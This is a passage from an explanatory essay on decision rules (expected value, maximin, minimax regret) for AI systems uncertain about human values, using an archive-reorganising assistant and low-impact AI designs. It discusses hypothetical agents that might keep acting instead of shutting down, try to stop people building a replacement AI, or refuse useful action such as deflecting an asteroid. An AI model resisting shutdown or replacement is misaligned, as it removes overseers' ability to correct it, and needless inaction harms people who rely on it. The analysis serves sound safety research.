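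A rule that doesn't use a prior must give up at least one of these conditions. Maximin and minimax regret can both rank an option equal to one that dominates it, and minimax regret also lets a new option change how the agent ranks the old ones. Leximin restores strict dominance to maximin by comparing the next-worst values when the worst ones tie, but duplicating a candidate can then change the ranking, since leximin ranks x and y equal before the duplication and prefers y afterwards. The proof doesn't apply to an agent with a prior. If the agent thought the two original candidates equally probable, each copy of the second has half the probability of the first, so swapping the values of the first candidate and a copy can change how the agent ranks the options.

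Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Applied to value functions, this rule would merge exact copies, but it would still separate two candidates that agree about the archive and disagree about some other task. He concedes that the number of states would probably grow enormously.

### Near-copies in preference data

A version of this problem arises in training reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this training as a kind of election among responses. With complete data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley-Terry model ranks each response by how often people would prefer it to a randomly drawn rival, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers. If many of the rivals are versions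 of one answer, the responses that beat that answer gain an advantage. The copies in the archive case were value functions rather than responses, but both results come from averaging over a list whose make-up is partly accidental.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard training method is not robust to such near-copies. They also ran a small test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini responded to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data scored romance highest, but one trained on data with extra near-copies scored art highest.

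Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, three responses sit at corners of a unit square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very close to the last one raises the weight there from 0.375 to a combined 0.42, whereas equal weighting would raise it from a third to a half. They prove that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy changes the learned rewards very little, and in the Paris test the scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

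The proof assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, which real datasets rarely contain. The test shows that copies can do harm, but Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often they do. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on how "close" is defined, which involves both the numerical representation of the text and the distance measure. If the representation places two opposite answers near each other, the method will treat them as near-copies.

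Whether a decision rule should ignore duplicates depends on whether the candidates are guesses about one person's values or the actual views of several people. Suppose four people share the archive, and three hold H1 while one holds H2. The three entries for H1 then represent three people, so ignoring the repetition means ignoring a majority. Maximin and minimax regret do ignore it, and would give the same answers if forty people held H1.

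### Improbable candidates with extreme values

The worst-case rules handle duplicate candidates well but improbable ones badly. Suppose the designers add H3, under which the untouched archive is irreplaceable evidence, so A, B and C are worth 100, 0 and 0. Or suppose they add H4, under which leaving the archive alone does damage, so the values are −50, 0 and 0. In either case, they give the new candidate a probability of 0.001 and scale down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1.

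| Candidate set | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | C | A | B |
| H1, H2 and H3 (100, 0, 0) | C | A | A |
| H1, H2 and H4 (−50, 0, 0) | C | B | B |
| H1 only | C | C | C |
| H2 only | A | A | A |

Adding H3 gives B and C a regret of 100 each, so minimax regret switches to A, whose largest regret is still 10. Adding H4 lowers A's worst case to −50, so maximin switches to B, whose worst case is still −2. The averages hardly change, and with H3 included they are 0.1, 4.40 and 6.39 for A, B and C.

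Making the new candidate less probable wouldn't undo either switch. Minimax regret switches to A whenever H3 values A above 10, even if H3's probability is one in a trillion. Maximin switches to B whenever H4 values A below −2.

The expected value rule's choice can change too, but only at much higher stakes. If H3 has probability ε and values A at V, then A overtakes C when εV is greater than 6.4(1 − ε). At a probability of 0.001, V must exceed about 6,400, and at one in a million, about 6.4 million. H4 can't change this rule's choice at any stakes, because it counts only against A, which the agent had already rejected. A candidate opposed to C can change the choice at lower stakes. If it has probability 0.001 and values A and B at 0, the agent switches to B once the candidate values C below about −2,000.

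Under expected value, a candidate with very low probability can still determine the choice if it assigns high enough stakes. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One person lies collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand room. A utilitarian candidate with probability 0.99 assigns −1 to going left and −2 to going right. A deontological candidate with probability 0.01 assigns −10,000 to going left and −1,000 to going right, because it treats rescuing someone in plain view as a near-absolute duty. The probability-weighted averages are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. With these values, it would do so whenever the deontological candidate's probability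 was above about one in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the expected value rule is as fanatical as their definition allows. They regard maximin as extremely vulnerable too, and H3 shows that minimax regret is no better.

### Remedies for fanaticism and their costs

One remedy is to bound the utilities. If every candidate must assign values between −100 and 100, a new candidate with a probability below about 1 per cent can't change the expected value choice in the archive case. This is because C leads B by 2 on average, and the new candidate can shift that lead by at most 200 times its probability. The bound only makes sense if the candidates share a common scale, which is difficult to choose. It also does little for maximin and minimax regret, because the values H3 and H4 assign are already within it.

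Designers could instead delete every candidate below some probability, which would protect all three rules. But this requires the prior that maximin and minimax regret were supposed to do without, and it brings back the problem of copies. If someone divided H2 into 250 slightly different versions with a probability of 0.0008 each, a cut-off of 0.001 would delete them all, although their combined probability is 0.2.

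Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives to the average. One is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme valuations of each option before averaging the rest. The other ranks options by their weighted median. They prove that the median is not fanatical at all, and it would send the robot left. In the archive case, though, the median of each option is its value under H1, because H1 has more than half the probability. The agent would therefore pick C even if a full reorganisation were worth −8 million under H2. That seems a large risk to take when H2 has one chance in five of being right.

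Every solution to this problem may have a serious drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2021) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories favour giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of something enormous enough. Timid theories, which include those that bound the utilities, permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories allow one prospect to be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

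Some philosophers accept fanaticism because of the problems with rejecting it. According to a summary of Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism*, the argument starts with someone who holds that a sure gain, however small, always beats a tiny chance of any gain, however large. If the probability falls in small steps from certainty to that tiny chance, there must be a step where no prize at the lower probability, however large, beats any prize at the higher one, however small. It is hard to see why so slight a difference in probability should matter that much.

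For an AI system, the more practical worry is the source of the enormous values. A defensible value of 6,400 is a reason to leave the archive alone, but if the same value comes from a badly fitted reward model, the agent is acting on an error. The expected value rule gives the value the same weight in both cases.

### When the true value function is missing

Designers can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a candidate that turns out to be right. If they never thought of H2, all three rules would pick C, and the largest possible shortfall calculated under minimax regret would be zero. If the person did depend on the old arrangement, the real shortfall would be 8.

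Worst-case guarantees hold only if the true value function is on the list of candidates. With H1 and H2 on the list, B never falls short of the best option by more than 4, but if H3 is true it falls short by 100. Maximin guarantees that A is worth at least 0, but under H4 it is worth −50. The expected value rule gives no such guarantee, but it in effect assigns any missing function a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

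Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the available feedback and choose the output whose largest loss over that set is smallest. When the task is planning, the loss is the regret of the chosen policy, so their method is minimax regret. In their simulation, a learner must estimate how strongly a person prefers one driving policy to another. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the remaining reward functions give figures from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function from the set could be off by as much as 1.64.

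More feedback shrinks the set and tightens the bound. But all the simulated feedback was consistent with Alice's true reward. A single misreported comparison might have led the learner to rule out her real preferences, and the figure of 0.82 would then have guaranteed nothing.

Other recent work relaxes a different assumption but still assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) allows for false answers, but assumes that the person's reward function lies in the space the designers chose. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a learner whose available policies can't exactly reproduce an expert's behaviour, and aims for a policy that does well under any reward in a class assumed to contain the true one.

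A class of candidate reward models that is too narrow can fail even when people agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Changing a weight to fit one comparison also changes the score of every other response with that feature. The fit favours the kinds of difference that appear in many comparisons or affect the scores most, and it can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every rater chose. This wouldn't happen if each response's score could be set independently.

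### Why widening the set is expensive

Listing more candidates as a precaution can lower an option's worst case, which maximin uses, or raise its largest regret, which minimax regret uses, but it can never improve either. Adding H3 changes the minimax regret choice from B to A. If H3 is false, the agent has accepted a possible shortfall of 10 instead of 4 and has given up an average of 4.4 under the original prior.

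Maximin and minimax regret rank all the options equally if the set of candidates is wide enough. Suppose the designers include every function that gives each option some value between −100 and 100. Each option then has a worst case of −100 and a largest regret of 200, so A, B and C tie under both rules. If the agent may randomise, it minimises its largest expected regret by picking each option with probability one third.

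Under the expected value rule, the designers could give all these extra functions a combined probability of 0.1, spread evenly so that they favour no option. Their contributions cancel, and C still leads B by 5.76 to 3.96. The true function now has a nonzero probability, which evidence can raise. This is an advantage, but it depends on how the designers spread the 0.1. Nobody has evidence about functions that nobody has considered, so an even spread is another application of the Laplace rule. The expected value rule becomes fanatical again if the spread favours one option at very high stakes.

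Widening the set of candidates can't cover every possibility either. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that many hypotheses may fit the known facts although "our minds are unfitted to conceive" them. A family of functions defined by a formula can include some that no one has thought of individually, but only if they depend on features that someone thought to measure.

### How designers build the set

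Manski's method is to combine the data with assumptions that people find credible, and to accept that the result will usually be a range. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range that fewer people will believe. Applying this method to values takes some care. Suppose the designers know that A is worth 0, B is worth between −2 and 6, and C is worth between −8 and 10, which are the extremes of H1 and H2. If they allow every combination within these ranges, they include a person for whom B is worth −2 and C is worth 10, and another for whom B is worth 6 and C is worth −8. The largest regrets become 10 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C, so minimax regret switches from B to A. Each option's range is the same as before, but the designers have dropped the assumption that someone who likes a full reorganisation also likes a partial one.

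In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or comparison, removes the reward functions that conflict with it, and those that remain form the candidate set. For demonstrations, the designers have to say how far from ideal the person's behaviour might be. Suppose the person once faced the same three options and chose B. If the designers assume the choice was perfect, they must reject both H1 and H2, since neither ranks B first. If they allow for a shortfall of up to 2, only H2 remains, and all three rules pick A, which the person had passed over. Both candidates remain only if the designers allow for a shortfall of 4.

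*Inverse Reward Design* uses probabilities instead of a sharp cut-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The parameter β represents how much the robot trusts the designer's skill. In one of their approximations, the robot treats the written objective as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour that objective produces, so greater trust means counting the same evidence more times.

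When a system serves many people, developers can survey them. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, discuss a process that collects people's judgements about simulated dilemmas, infers a reward function for each person and combines the results. They interpret the weight on an ethical theory as the share of people who endorse it, but argue that the survey weights shouldn't apply unchanged in a real emergency. They argue that a small robot, which may not have time to predict consequences reliably, should give less weight to a theory that relies on such predictions, even if most people endorsed it in the survey.

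Adjusting the weights separately for each action can lead an agent to choose an action that every theory ranks lower, a result Szabo and Modgil compare to Simpson's paradox in statistics. Suppose one theory values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 2 and 1. If the first theory gets a weight of 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, and the other theory gets the rest, the weighted averages are 2.8 and 8.2, so the agent takes the second action. Szabo and Modgil think this can be acceptable, because an unreliable valuation shouldn't count in full. It is still a serious drawback for a designer who wants the agent to follow the theories whenever they all agree.

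Each of these methods leaves some value functions out, and engineers make many of the exclusions when they choose features, tolerances and raters. Economists have argued for longer about who should make such choices. Manski cites Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, should specify what counts as social welfare. Manski adds that in practice researchers pick welfare functions partly by guessing at society's values and partly for mathematical convenience. Reward classes raise the same concern, and the decision rule affects how much power the people who compile the list have. To change the decision under the expected value rule, they must list a candidate and also persuade someone to give it substantial weight or very high stakes. Under minimax regret, listing H3 is enough to keep the archive as it is, which gives people a reason to propose candidates they don't believe in.

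## Which rules favour leaving things as they are?

A candidate that rates change as bad affects the choice most under maximin when doing nothing is the reference point. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed this combination as a way to build an AI that has little effect on the world. In her design, every candidate assigns a value of zero to the status quo, which is what the agent expects to happen if it shuts down immediately. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The archive assistant's case already has this reference point, because leaving the archive as it is (A) is worth 0 under both H1 and H2.

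### A veto for every candidate

Shutting down (A) has a worst case of zero, so under maximin the agent never chooses a policy whose worst case is negative. Its expected result is therefore at least as good as shutting down, whichever candidate account of human values is right. But a loss under any one candidate rules a policy out, however improbable that candidate and however large the gain under the other. Reorganising part of the archive (B) gains 6 under H1 but loses 2 under H2, so the agent rejects it. An option can beat A only by being better under both candidates, like a light tidy-up worth 3 under H1 and 1 under H2.

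The veto doesn't depend on the candidates' units, since changing a unit can't turn a loss into a gain. Units matter only when the agent chooses among the options that aren't vetoed.

Taylor noticed that the veto can stop the agent from doing anything at all. Suppose the candidate set contains a value function v and its opposite, −v. An option worth 4 under v is worth −4 under −v, and vice versa, so the veto blocks every option except those worth exactly 0 under both. The same can happen when the candidates aren't exact opposites. If three people each want a larger share of a fixed amount of storage, giving one of them more means giving someone else less, so the agent doesn't change the shares.

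Opposed candidates don't have this effect under expected value or minimax regret. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 0, 4 and 10 under v, and 0, −4 and −10 under −v. The expected value rule picks C if v is more probable than −v, and A if it is less probable. The largest regrets are 10 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so minimax regret picks B. With two opposite candidates, minimax regret always picks the option whose value is closest to halfway between the highest and lowest values available, which may or may not be inaction.

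This is a further cost of adding candidates as a precaution, since a wider set is more likely to contain opposites.

### Adding a favoured objective

To get some useful work out of such an agent, Taylor added a term for a favoured objective, u. The agent then maximises

ε u(x) + minᵢ vᵢ(x),

where ε is a small positive number and all the values are expected values. If u is H1, the scores of A, B and C are 0, 6ε − 2 and 10ε − 8. The agent leaves the archive alone when ε is below one third, picks B when it is between one third and 1.5, and picks C above that. Since shutting down scores zero, the agent will accept a loss under some candidate only if the loss is no more than ε times the gain on u.

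*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses a similar formula, u − μR. R is a penalty for making the world different from how it would have been if the AI had never been switched on, and μ sets the penalty's weight. In one version, R is the largest change in expected value, up or down, across a large set of value functions. Taylor's formula comes close to this if her set includes the opposite of every candidate, because the worst case is then minus the largest change. Otherwise her design is more permissive, since it does not penalise an improvement under every candidate, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's measure counts it as impact.

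The weight is hard to set in either design. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next one. The archive case has a similar jump if B isn't available. As ε rises past 0.8, Taylor's agent goes straight from leaving the archive alone to a full reorganisation, with a loss of 8 if H2 is right. There may be no safe setting, because the mere knowledge that the AI has done something could affect economic policy or later AI research, so any action might count as high impact.

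Taylor also considered what would happen if people tried to shut the agent down. If they are less likely to press the shutdown button when u is correct, the best policy may pursue u less after a press. This works only if the agent learns something new about the candidates from the press. Even then, the agent might not stop. If it has reorganised part of the archive and then learns that u was wrong, it could improve its worst case by restoring the old arrangement, so it might start doing that instead of shutting down. Taylor thought this could be quite dangerous, because people may not trust the agent's calculations at that point.

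The guarantee against losses also depends on what the agent knows. A plan that looks harmless on average to the agent can look harmful to people who know more, so the designers need to give the agent all their information. But if that information already settles what the agent would otherwise learn about the candidates, the agent can't learn any more about them from later observations. Taylor saw no way to fix this without weakening the guarantee.

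One commenter worried that if the set included a mistaken value function, the agent might foresee people noticing the mistake and building a new AI without that function, and try to stop them. Taylor replied that the status quo already includes people building the new AI. Stopping them would be worse than shutting down according to the new AI's value function, so the agent would not do it if that function was in its set.

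The commenter also expected the agent to attend only to a candidate that scored much lower than the others. Giving every candidate the same zero removes the simplest form of this problem, but Taylor conceded that the agent would still spend more resources on a candidate whose value is hard to raise. Suppose an hour's work adds either 1 under one candidate or 0.1 under another. With ten hours, a maximin agent spends about nine on the second candidate, and both end up at about 0.9. The commenter suggested a rule that starts out closer to averaging and approaches maximin as the agent's resources grow. Another suggestion was a soft minimum, which gives most of the weight to the lowest values but some to the rest.

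### A vote between the status quo and a proposal

In Taylor's design, maximin favours the status quo because of where the designers put the zero. Maximin can also favour it because people know more about the present than about the alternatives. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who wants the highest average welfare and must either keep a policy or replace it with a proposal. Everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale. The planner knows everyone's current welfare and holds a compulsory vote, in which everyone votes for the policy that is better for them. The result shows how many people would gain from the proposal, but not how much anyone would gain or lose.

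Suppose everyone's welfare is now 0.4 and 45 per cent vote for the proposal. Its supporters would get between 0.4 and 1, and its opponents between 0 and 0.4. Average welfare would therefore be at least 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.18, and at most 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. Under maximin the planner compares 0.4 with 0.18 and keeps the status quo. Even if 99 per cent voted for the proposal, its lowest possible average would be 0.396, still below 0.4, because the other 1 per cent might fall to 0. Manski proves that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the vote, though if the vote were unanimous, dominance would favour the proposal.

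Under minimax regret, the planner also considers what people might miss if the status quo stays. Keeping it could fall short by 0.67 − 0.4 = 0.27 and changing it by 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, so the planner adopts the proposal. In general, if everyone's current welfare is w and the vote share is s, keeping the status quo can fall short by s(1 − w) and changing it by (1 − s)w. The first shortfall is larger whenever s is greater than w, and the planner then adopts the proposal. Manski shows that the same threshold applies when people's current welfare differs, with w as the average.

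A planner who maximises expected value uses the same threshold if their average estimate for the proposal is the midpoint of the range, (w + s)/2. In the example, the midpoint is 0.425, which is above 0.4, so this planner would choose the proposal. A more pessimistic planner might keep the status quo.

| Welfare now | Vote for the proposal | Possible average under the proposal | Largest regret if kept | Largest regret if changed | Maximin | Minimax regret | Majority rule |
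|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 0.18 to 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 | Keep | Change | Keep |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.12 to 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.28 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.24 | Keep | Keep | Change |
| 0.4 | 99% | 0.396 to 0.994 | 0.594 | 0.004 | Keep | Change | Change |

Minimax regret favours the status quo more as people's present welfare rises. Neither majority rule nor a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for change takes present welfare into account. Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that requires a larger majority for change when present welfare is higher, and thinks societies that want to maximise average welfare should seriously consider one.

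The result depends heavily on the ends of the scale. Manski's example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to value health, with death at 0 and perfect health at 1. He notes that some studies let people rate very bad health below 0. If the proposal's opponents could end up at −1 instead of 0, the proposal's lowest possible average in the first row would fall to −0.37. Changing could then fall short of the status quo by as much as 0.77, so minimax regret would favour keeping the status quo.

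### Bewley's inertia rule

An agent can also favour the status quo when it considers more than the worst candidate. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley drops the usual assumption that an agent can compare any two options. The agent has a set of priors instead of one, and it prefers one option to another only if that option has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers.

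Suppose the archive assistant puts the probability of H1 between 0.7 and 0.9. B and C both have higher averages than A throughout that range, and C's is higher than B's, so the assistant picks C. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.9, B still has a higher average than A throughout, but C averages −2.6 at the lower end, so only B can replace A. If the range goes down to 0.2, B averages −0.4 there, so the assistant leaves the archive alone.

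When the range of probabilities runs from 0 to 1, an option must be better than the status quo under every candidate, which is Taylor's veto. Bewley's rule has the advantage that evidence can narrow the range, so the agent may eventually act even while H2 remains a candidate.

*Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa, 2019) also describes a kind of inertia that depends on evidence. Its decision maker considers several theories, one of which is that the current choice is the best, and changes nothing as long as that theory beats the others. Enough contrary cases can persuade this decision maker to change, whereas Taylor's agent would not change after any number of cases while H2 remained in the candidate set.

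### When the status quo deserves extra weight

The expected value rule has no built-in preference for inaction, but it can still recommend waiting if an action is irreversible. Suppose nobody can undo a full reorganisation, and the assistant will learn from the archive's owner tomorrow whether H1 or H2 is right. Choosing C today averages 6.4. Waiting averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the assistant can then choose C if H1 is right and A if H2 is right. If the delay reduces the value of the outcome under H1, waiting is still better as long as the reduction is less than 2. If C were easy to undo, the assistant would have little reason to wait, since it could reorganise the archive today and put it back tomorrow if necessary.

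Other methods build caution about irreversible actions into the objective. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several that penalise an agent for making some states of the world harder to reach. The simplest measures how hard it would be to get back to a baseline state, but it penalises all irreversible actions equally. A later version, relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability over all possible states, so an action that closes off many of them gets a larger penalty.

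*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that these penalties also discourage irreversible changes that people want. It gives a different reason for caution, which is that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so an arbitrary change is more likely than inaction to make things worse. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot can infer that she avoided breaking it.

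Their algorithm calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state under each possible reward function, taking into account everything she might have done before. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as an implicit human choice. If a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet that nobody has walked on, it can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

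This argument treats the status quo as evidence. If the prior of 0.8 on H1 didn't already take the archive's arrangement into account, the assistant should update that prior based on how much more likely the arrangement is under H2 than under H1. Under the expected value rule, it would switch from C to B if the arrangement were more than about 2.7 times as likely under H2, and to A if it were more than 12 times as likely. An arrangement the owner has kept up for ten years is better evidence than one left over from last week's office move. The request to sort out the archive is evidence in the other direction.

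The present state can also be a reason to act. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty and inferred that it should pick more. Used alone, the inferred reward tends to favour doing nothing, because it usually rates the present state highest. Shah and colleagues therefore combined it with a reward for the robot's task.

The method has limits even in these small worlds, where the researchers supplied the relevant features and the robot knew what its actions would do. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it, while methods that penalised change left it intact. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes passed it. Shah and colleagues also note that their method wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the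 atmosphere, because the oxygen is there in spite of human action.

### When doing nothing is harmful

In a changing world, "leaving things as they are" can mean several things. Naiff and Goel first consider measuring change from the world's state when the agent started. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes made by people or by nature. In one test by Shah and colleagues, a robot penalised for any departure from the initial state immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

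An agent could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It might then try to undo its own earlier actions, even if people had come to rely on them. A third option is to compare the world with what would happen if the agent stopped acting now, but for a self-driving car on a bend, that would be a crash.

Taylor's design requires every candidate to give shutting down the value zero, which can hide how bad such a crash is. Suppose steering is worth 1,000 more than crashing under one candidate and 1 less under another, which may just be a badly fitted reward model. Under maximin the agent lets the car crash, because crashing is worth zero under both candidates and steering could be worth less. Under minimax regret it steers, because crashing could fall short of the better option by 1,000 and steering by only 1. Under the expected value rule it also steers,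 unless the second candidate has a probability above about 99.9 per cent.

The same thing happens with H4, which made maximin switch from A to B. Under H4, A, B and C are worth −50, 0 and 0, but Taylor's design changes these values to 0, 50 and 50. The damage from inaction then counts as a gain from acting. Under maximin, that gain can't make up for B's loss of 2 under H2, so the rule picks A again. Minimax regret picks B with either set of values.

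Shah and colleagues tested a case where the robot had to act to keep something going. A toy train needed a new battery every ten steps, but the robot's written objective mentioned only reaching a door. Robots that penalised side effects counted replacing the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. The robot that learned from the initial state saw that the train was running and that one battery was missing, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and replaced the battery.

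In a more extreme example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser to deflect it. They suggest splitting the job between two AIs. Each calculates one of the laser's two coordinates and is designed to count only outcomes in which the other AI is switched off. In those outcomes the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

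### Guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Its highest priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training could leave it with harmful values or mistaken views that people need to correct. It also says that people need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes in the transition to powerful AI.

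Anthropic, however, doesn't regard inaction as safe by default. It writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that too much caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading their requests neither too literally nor too liberally.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, calls for good judgement in situations instructions don't cover, and for faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences.

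*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a model should check with people if it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The model may point out consequences someone has overlooked, such as the regret that might follow an angry email, but it shouldn't privately decide what the person "really" wants. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

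## How is each rule computed when actions have long-run effects?

An agent can apply any of the rules to three options by filling in a table, but there are too many policies to do the same for them. A problem with only 10 states and 5 actions has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The agent needs a way to find the best policy without listing them all.

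### From policies to frequencies

The standard method is to choose a policy's visitation frequencies (the discounted totals of how often it takes each action in each state) instead of choosing the policy directly. Suppose an assistant tries each day to tidy an untidy archive, with a 0.5 chance of success, and rests once it succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9. If x is the frequency of trying, the first day contributes 1 and later attempts happen only after a failure, so x = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × x, which gives about 1.82. If y is the frequency of resting in the tidy state, then y = 0.9 × 0.5 × x + 0.9 × y, which gives about 8.18.

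If each attempt costs 1 and each tidy day is worth 2, the policy's value is 2 × 8.18 − 1.82, or about 14.5. If the owner dislikes the new arrangement and each tidy day is worth −1, the value is −10. Only the rewards differ between the two cases, so the agent doesn't have to recalculate the frequencies.

The frequencies of any policy satisfy a balance equation for each state s:

Σₐ f(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′).

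Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, γ is the discount factor, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, and the second sum is over every s′ and a′. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies produced by some policy, possibly a randomised one. Under that policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

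In the problem with 10 states and 5 actions, the agent therefore chooses 50 numbers subject to 10 equations. The problem of maximising a weighted sum under such constraints is called a linear program, and standard software solves large ones quickly.

### Average and worst-case values

Unless the agent can learn more about the reward function, the expected value rule requires solving only one linear program, using the average of the candidate reward functions. Any ordinary planning algorithm also works, and extra candidates add almost no computation.

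For maximin, McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, give a linear program for a finite list of candidates. Written with rewards instead of costs, it maximises a number z subject to the balance equations and

z ≤ rᵢ · f for every candidate i.

The largest possible z is the best worst case. The main example is a robot that must cross a building without being seen by a hidden sensor, which an opponent can put in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The best plan picks at random among several routes. In another example, welding robots compete before three judges, who care about speed, power use and precision. Any judge can reject a robot. A planner that maximises the lowest of the three scores applies maximin to three value functions.

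A long list of candidates can make the linear program too big. If an opponent can put sensors in any two of 100 positions, there are 4,950 possible cost functions. To deal with this, McMahan and colleagues start from a few policies and a few cost functions, solve that small game, and then add each side's best reply to the other's solution. On their path-planning problems, their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) combines the same method with a standard planner.

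For candidate sets defined by linear constraints on the rewards, Regan and Boutilier alternate between two linear programs. One finds the best policy against the reward functions collected so far, and the other finds the worst reward function for that policy.

Maximin is easier to compute if the designers know only a separate range for each reward. Frequencies are never negative, so every policy does worst when each reward is at the bottom of its range, and a maximin agent can plan for those lowest rewards. An agent using the expected value rule with an even prior over each range would plan for the midpoints.

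Designers can also compromise between these extremes. Xu and Mannor show that when only the rewards are uncertain, a sequence of linear programs can find every efficient compromise between a policy's value under one nominal reward function and its worst-case value.

These methods assume that the agent may randomise. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a worst-case model that limits how many states can depart from their nominal rewards. Researchers already had an efficient way to compute the best randomised policy in that model. The 2024 paper shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only one final reward can change, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in time polynomial in its size. A designer who requires predictable behaviour may therefore make even maximin hard to compute.

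### Why regret is harder

Minimax regret is also easy to compute for a short list of candidates if randomising is allowed. The agent first plans for each candidate separately to find the best achievable value vᵢ* under that candidate. It then solves one linear program that minimises δ subject to the balance equations and vᵢ* − rᵢ · f ≤ δ for every candidate i. In the archive case, this gives the mixture of B and C whose largest average regret is 3.2.

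Regan and Boutilier address the harder case, in which the candidate set contains every reward function that satisfies some linear constraints. They write the problem as

min over f, max over g, max over r, of (r · g − r · f).

The agent chooses a policy f. An imagined adversary then chooses a reward function r and a rival policy g to make f fall as far short of g as possible. If each reward has its own range, the adversary raises the rewards that g collects more often than f and lowers those that f collects more often. The worst reward function and the best rival policy therefore depend on each other.

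The term r · g multiplies two unknowns, so the adversary's problem isn't a linear program. At least one worst reward function sets every reward to the top or bottom of its range, but checking them all with 50 rewards would mean checking 2⁵⁰ functions, about a quadrillion. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, credit a 2009 paper by Xu and Mannor with showing that the general problem is NP-hard.

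### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier solve this with constraint generation, a procedure that alternates between two problems to collect the adversary's most damaging choices one at a time.

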